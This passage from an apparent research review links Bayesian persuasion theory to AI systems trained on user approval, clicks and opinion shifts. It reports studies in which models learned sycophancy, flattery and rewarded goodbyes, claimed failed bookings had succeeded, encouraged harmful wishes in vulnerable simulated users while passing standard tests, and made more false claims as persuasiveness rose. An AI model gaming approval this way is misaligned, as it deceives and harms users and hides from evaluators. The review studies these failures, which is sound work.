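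The belief estimates were compared with people's beliefs for only one text, Patagonia's. Fifty-five people recruited online compared pairs of descriptions, such as "chic and durable" and "chic and not durable", and said which was more likely to fit the products. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the beliefs inferred from these answers. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the four product types in the same order as people, but its probabilities were less similar to theirs. Both models' estimates varied less than people's.

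This is encouraging for the method but provides little evidence about persuasion. The participants answered as an imagined customer, so their answers don't show that the text changed their own beliefs. Nobody tested the improved slogans on people either. The rising scores came from GPT-5.2's predictions, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring texts will also tend to keep texts that GPT-5.2 overrates.

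### A test of whether messages inform

Because people can reason badly in many ways, it helps that Bayes' rule provides a test that doesn't depend on a particular model of error. A Bayesian receiver can't expect new information to move her belief in any particular direction. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* starts from this fact too. But an outsider who knows the true state can expect the receiver's belief in the truth not to fall on average.

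Suppose $\theta$ is the true state. Bayes' rule gives $\varphi(s\mid\theta)=\Pr(s)\,\mu(\theta\mid s)/\mu(\theta)$, so her average belief in $\theta$ when it is true is

$$\sum_s\varphi(s\mid\theta)\,\mu(\theta\mid s)=\frac{\sum_s\Pr(s)\,\mu(\theta\mid s)^2}{\mu(\theta)}\;\ge\;\frac{\left(\sum_s\Pr(s)\,\mu(\theta\mid s)\right)^2}{\mu(\theta)}=\mu(\theta).$$

The middle inequality holds because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average (Cauchy–Schwarz). The last step follows because posteriors average to the prior.

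In the judge example with $q=3/7$, a guilty defendant always produces the signal "convict", so the judge's belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5. An innocent defendant produces "convict" 3/7 of the time, so her belief in guilt falls to an average of $\frac{3}{7}\times0.5=0.214$. In both cases her belief moves toward the truth on average, even though her verdicts don't improve.

The proof assumes that the receiver knows the scheme and updates by Bayes' rule. Her prior can be wrong, because $\mu$ can be any prior she holds and $\Pr(s)$ can be the message frequencies she expects. This limits what the test can detect, as the table shows for innocent defendants.

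| Judge and scheme | Belief in guilt before | Average belief in guilt after | Passes the test | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard judge, $q=3/7$ | 0.30 | 0.21 | Yes | 70% |
| Leaves half the weight on her prior, $q=0.18$ | 0.30 | 0.21 | Yes | 87% |
| Mistaken prior, $q=9/11$ | 0.45 | 0.41 | Yes | 43% |
| Framed from 0.30 to 0.45, $q=9/11$ | 0.30 | 0.41 | No | 43% |
| Counts each report twice, $q=0.65$ | 0.30 | 0.33 | No | 54% |
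| Trusts the 3/7 scheme while he always says "convict" | 0.30 | 0.50 | No | 30% |

The judge with the mistaken prior becomes slightly less wrong about innocent defendants, on average, while convicting 82% of them. So a system could pass the test and still lead people to very bad decisions. The framed judge reaches the same outcome but fails the test because the researcher measured her belief before the framing. She would have passed if he had measured it afterwards. In an experiment on an AI assistant, the first measurement has to come before the assistant writes anything.

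Stubborn updating, in which people mix their old belief into the new one, also passes the test. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* notes that this bias still satisfies the averaging rule, and it makes a movement towards the truth smaller but doesn't reverse it. A failure therefore points to overreaction, double counting, framing, or a false belief about the sender, all of which are more harmful than stubbornness.

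### Arguing both sides of a factual claim

A researcher can apply the test to people by randomly assigning an AI system to argue for or against a claim whose truth is known, and asking participants for a probability before and after the conversation. Suppose the system argues for the truth in half of the conversations and against it in the other half. If the first group moves 12 points towards the truth and the second moves 8 points away, the average belief in the truth has risen by 2 points, and the system passes. If the second group instead moves 14 points away, the average has fallen by 1 point, which means that the participants weren't updating by Bayes' rule or didn't know that the system was equally likely to argue either side.

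Detecting small differences would require large samples. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 2,500 people for an average fall of 1 point to be twice the standard error. The researcher would also need to test many claims, because the honest evidence on any single claim may happen to point the wrong way, and then even perfect reasoners who saw it would all move away from the truth.

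Researchers didn't design the trials of personalised persuasion for this purpose. Salvi and colleagues measured agreement with a proposition, which is an attitude. Attitudes depend partly on a person's values, so there is no true state to approach, and a perfect reasoner could shift in either direction. The deltas on r/ChangeMyView cover changes in both attitudes and factual beliefs, and the assistant in *Personalized to Persuade* argued only one side.

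*Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a reduction in belief in conspiracy theories, which concerns matters of fact. The result is encouraging evidence about conversations that argue against a false belief. It can't show whether the model persuaded people because it had better evidence or because it argues well, since a system that could move people equally far in either direction would produce the same reduction. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to instruct the same model to promote the same conspiracy theories, and afterward correct what it had told participants. The ratio of the two effects would be better evidence of how well people's reasoning protects them than either effect alone.

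### Conversations without a list of states

A more basic objection to all of these models is that they assume a fixed list of possible states and let the scheme determine what each message means. Real conversations meet neither assumption. For example, someone who asks an assistant about her marriage couldn't list the possible states of the world, and a warm sentence can be information, comfort or flattery depending on who reads it.

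The best reply is that the theory needs much less than this suggests. The state only has to distinguish the cases that matter to a decision. For the founder with a business plan, "the plan has a serious flaw" and "it doesn't" may be enough, however many kinds of flaw there are. Messages don't need agreed meanings either. Because any set of posteriors that averages to the prior is achievable, the theory can describe a 400-word reply by the belief the founder holds after reading it. This still holds under De Clippel and Zhang's distorted rules, because a message's effect depends on how likely it was in each state, not on its label. Researchers can ask her what she believes after reading the reply, without deciding what any sentence in it meant.

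The reply fails when the conversation changes what she thinks is possible. Galperti (2015) models a persuader who takes seriously a possibility that the audience has ruled out. If the judge gives zero probability to the police having planted the evidence, ordinary evidence can't raise that probability under Bayes' rule. If she then sees something that could happen only if the police planted it, the formula divides zero by zero and doesn't determine her new belief. Galperti studies when a persuader would choose to surprise its audience in this way and when it would rather hide what it knows. An assistant does something similar if it suggests to a lonely user that her friends may be plotting against her. She had no prior for that, so the averaging rule doesn't limit how strongly she comes to believe it.

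The sender may also influence how the receiver understands its messages, as in *Strategic Interpretations* by Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen. De Clippel and Zhang describe this as giving the receiver a dictionary that the sender has chosen, and report that the sender can then sometimes persuade her completely. A chatbot could write part of that dictionary by explaining what its own confidence ratings mean.

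The objection therefore weakens the theory's reassurances more than its warnings. The judge's minimum accuracy and the limit on the prosecutor's convictions both depend on a complete list of states and on the judge knowing how likely each message is in each state. A system that learns from users' reactions doesn't need either condition. It can try one wording, see whether the user does what the system is rewarded for, and then try another, even if no one has specified what the words mean or what the user believed beforehand.

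## What do AI systems trained on people's reactions learn to do?

Several companies have published accounts of systems they trained on what users liked, clicked or watched. In experiments, researchers have also rewarded models for pleasing simulated users or for changing real people's political opinions. These systems learn from reactions, as the sender does in online persuasion. But most are rewarded for approval or attention, which can rise even if no one's beliefs change.

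### Approval from live users

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained an assistant to earn more hearts. Meta began with a reward model, a second network that predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart, given up to ten previous turns of the conversation. The assistant then wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts.

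Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Hearts per million prompts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | 1,000 | 0.7% | |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1,097 | 2.0% | −4% |
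| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1,280 | 2.8% | −16% |

The moderate version's gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and Han and colleagues calculated it as if every prompt were an independent trial. Users often send several prompts, so the true interval is probably wider and may include zero. The aggressive version's gain is much less doubtful because its interval, 18.7% to 37.4%, is well above zero.

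The most visible change was in tone, with replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, although their length hardly changed. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. It had learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart when they sign off, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as the average reply to get one in the training data.

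But those goodbyes explain little of the gain. If they had kept their advantage, raising their share from 0.7% to 2.8% would have produced only about 2% more hearts. Most of the 28% must have come from changes that are harder to spot, and Han and colleagues think tone was the main one. They add that what a model learns from such a reward is difficult to find out, because users rather than researchers define it. Their reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

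The aggressive version gained 280 more hearts per million prompts by changing how it spoke to all its users. The few users who gave hearts strongly influenced what the others read.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a similar reward, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early assessment OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Han and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their assistant's helpfulness score fell as they gave hearts more weight, even though the weight on helpfulness stayed the same.

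OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable reactions of users who had tried it. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began a full withdrawal on Monday. OpenAI first promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and later promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

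OpenAI published no figures for how much the flattery or the approval rose, and didn't report a test that removed only the ratings signal, so Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause. They also found that their reward model's average score predicted how often users gave heart reactions across ten earlier versions of the assistant, with a correlation of 0.95, and they suggest using it to screen new versions alongside other checks. OpenAI's experience shows why the other checks are needed. If a company trains a model for approval and then tests it for approval, it will tend to miss the faults that the training caused.

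### Clicks and viewing time

Meta also trained a model, AdLlama, to write advertisements (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). An advertiser types some text, AdLlama suggests variations, and the advertiser picks which, if any, to run.

The training data came from advertisers who had tried several texts with the same image and audience. In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, counted as the better one. A reward model learned to predict these preferences, and training then maximised

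$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt built from the advertiser's text, $y$ is the suggested variation and $r$ is the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from the earlier model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which imitated well-written ads, and the last term discourages long texts. No term rewards accuracy, so the main protections against false promises are the KL term, which keeps the new model close to the earlier one, and the advertiser's own judgement.

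From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitating model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate ($p=0.03$) and created 18.5% more ad variations. The extra variations may explain part of the higher click-through rate, because Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing version more often.

A click serves the sender, so this case looks more like the prosecutor's than the chatbot cases do. But people click out of curiosity as well as conviction. Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to train on. They didn't measure what viewers believed about the products or whether buyers were satisfied, so we don't know what viewers gained. AdLlama worked from the advertiser's text and had no information about individual viewers.

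A video recommender has much more information about each person. The OneRec Team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system for Kuaishou's video apps, which have 400 million daily users. The system chooses the next video using about 3,000 entries on the viewer's profile and behaviour, and it learns from how people respond to its choices. Rewarding raw viewing time would favour long videos, so the team adjusts the reward for video length. In live tests, people spent 0.47% more time in one app and 0.74% more in the other than with the previous version. The team had also changed the system's architecture, so the increase can't all be attributed to learning from reactions.

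The OneRec Team uses live reactions because a system can learn to exploit errors in a reward model. Direct feedback removes that problem, but watching a video is still different from being glad to have watched it. Cursor's coding model is the closest equivalent among assistants.

### Learning whom to manipulate

None of these companies tested whether its system treated vulnerable users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users played by other language models. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In each iteration, the model talked to the simulated users, received their ratings, and learned to produce more of what they rated highly.

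| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tries it and has a good time | To leave out the drawbacks |
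| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations. In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users open to manipulation. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behave properly with the rest. It learned this even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

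This is the same result as in the five-judge case, but in a trained model. The reward was highest when the model treated the two kinds of user differently, and it could identify them from the conversation. Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model misleads all of them, a random sample of 100 conversations still has a 13% chance of including none of them. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

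The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in therapy chats but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to steer users away from booking. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most harmful replies, yet the model still learned to produce them from borderline conversations the filter let through.

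These experiments are now out of date as evidence of what models can do, although Williams and colleagues also found the problem in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments established what training does if some users reward harm, but not how many real users do, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated ratings. The researchers also concede that the setting with harmful actions was unrealistic.

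Experiments with real people support parts of this account. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people judging answers to factual and coding questions. In Han and colleagues' live test a year later, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may be emotionally exposed. But Han and colleagues compared kinds of conversation rather than kinds of people, so their result does not show whether the assistant singled out vulnerable users.

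### Rewarding changes of mind

Only a few experiments have targeted persuasion itself. The largest is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model that argued for one side, and rated their agreement again.

The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicts, at each turn, how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies per turn, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This method resembles Harris and colleagues' sender, which practises on a simulated receiver before communicating with the real one. The researchers also tried a simpler method, training a model to imitate about 9,000 of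 the most persuasive conversations.

| Comparison | Extra shift in opinion, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o against August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

With the reward model, the small Llama-3.1-8B shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selecting among them to make much difference. In online persuasion theory, this corresponds to a sender that explores too little to learn much.

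They also tested three ways of personalising, one of which gave the reward model each person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine demographic and political facts. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, knowing the user was decisive. The two results are compatible because different kinds of simulated users in that experiment rewarded opposite replies, while facts and evidence worked on most of the real people in the other.

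*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* comes closest to the formal theory. It trains a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as the sender in a persuasion game. The sender is given the state, the receiver's prior and both sides' payoffs, and writes a message. The receiver, another language model, then rates its support for the claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The sender's reward rises with that rating.

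Over three rounds of messages, the trained sender moved the receiver by 0.38 points, compared with 0.21 before training. With a single message, training raised the shift from about zero to 0.03. The improvement carried over to receivers not used in training, so the sender hadn't just learned one model's weaknesses. But the choice of receiver mattered more than the training. The untrained sender moved a Mistral model by 1.34 points, and training raised that to 1.67.

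This game differs from Kamenica and Gentzkow's in two ways. The receiver sees the message but not the sender's scheme, so the game lacks the kind of commitment the judge understood. The reward also depends only on the receiver's position, not on the state, and doesn't penalise false statements. The study didn't test the model's persuasion on people. Forty-five participants read transcripts and judged whether the receiver's changes of mind looked reasonable. Their judgements are a useful check on the simulation but provide little evidence of how the trained model would affect a person.

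### How far models get without this training

Current models persuade well even when nobody has trained them to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) simply instructed commercial models to argue with facts, and compared them with people in text chats about British policy. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

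In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

In these experiments, only the human persuaders learned from people's reactions. Forty-three of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but they shifted opinions by only 1.0 point more than before, which wasn't statistically significant. Each debater had about twenty scored conversations of their own to learn from, whereas the reward model in the 2025 experiments had more than 56,000.

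The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that a system rewarded for persuasion would first learn to say more.

### False claims

In the standard model, the prosecutor can't lie because "convict" means only what the known scheme makes it mean. But an assistant's sentences have ordinary meanings, so a claim that a policy saved £2 billion can be false whatever scheme produced it.

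In the 2025 experiments, persuasive systems made more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that systems combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore made between six and seven false claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

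The falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade people better. Training a system to persuade would then give it no particular reward for lying and none for checking its facts.

People showed little resistance to false claims in the 2026 experiments. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up ($r=0.05$). These figures rely on automated fact-checking, which will have made some mistakes. Such mistakes would weaken the measured correlation, but a similar procedure agreed well with professional fact-checkers in the earlier experiments ($r=0.84$).

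These listeners resemble the judge who still trusts the 3/7 scheme after the prosecutor has switched to a worse one. If listeners don't discount a system's claims as those claims become less accurate, their reactions provide no training signal to correct the decline. Accuracy then has to come from a separate reward or from outside checks.

### Approval and belief

The effects on opinion faded over time. A month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, people retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate shift. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of their participants five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

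These results concern one or a few conversations. An assistant that someone uses daily can renew its influence before that influence fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

The live tests leave a larger gap, because they didn't measure opinions at all. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 70% chance that her business plan is sound, and an assistant can tell whether it is. She gives a thumbs-up to 30% of encouraging replies and 10% of critical ones. An honest assistant earns approval for

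$$0.7\times30\%+0.3\times10\%=24\%$$

of its replies, and one that always encourages her earns 30%. Training on her ratings would therefore raise approval by a quarter, about as much as the aggressive version of Meta's assistant gained in hearts.

Whether her belief changes depends on what she thinks of the assistant. If she realises that it encourages everyone, she learns nothing from its praise and still thinks the plan has a 70% chance of being sound. If she thinks the assistant is honest, she becomes certain that the plan is sound, even in the 30% of cases where it isn't. The company sees the same 30% approval either way.

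The averaging rule limits the prosecutor only because he has to change the judge's belief to win a conviction. A reply can get a heart reaction by being warm, without changing any belief, so the rule doesn't limit approval. For the same reason, a large rise in approval is weak evidence that a system has become better at persuading.

Measuring opinions only partly closes the gap. Both of Hackenburg's studies measured attitudes to policies, so they can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth, which an experiment testing arguments on both sides of a factual claim could show.

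### How the cases compare with the model

Several cases match the theory's basic mechanism, in which a sender tries messages, observes reactions and keeps what works, but they match the rest of the theory less closely. None of these studies reports regret, because nobody knows the best possible scheme for a real audience. Most of the systems learned from a stored batch of past reactions rather than round by round, and none of the receivers knew the scheme behind the messages.

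| Case | What earned the reward | What the system knew about each person | Were beliefs measured? | Were lasting effects tested? | Main difference from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Hearts | Up to ten turns of conversation | No | No | Tone can win a heart without changing a decision |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other signals | The conversation and any stored memories | No | No | Approval stands in for the user's decision |
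| Jiang and colleagues | Clicks | Nothing | No | No | Advertisers choose which messages to send |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Viewing time, adjusted for length | Profile and past behaviour | No | No | The message is a video, with no particular state to report |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | A background description or the conversation | No, the users were simulated | No | Messages can be lies |
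| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Predicted change of opinion | Nothing, or opinions and demographic facts | Political opinions | After one month | False claims persuade |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No reward, only instructions | The conversation | Political opinions, and donations | After about 4 to 10 months | The AI doesn't learn from reactions |
| *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* | The receiver's support for a claim | The receiver's prior and payoffs | Only language models' positions | No | The receiver doesn't know the scheme |
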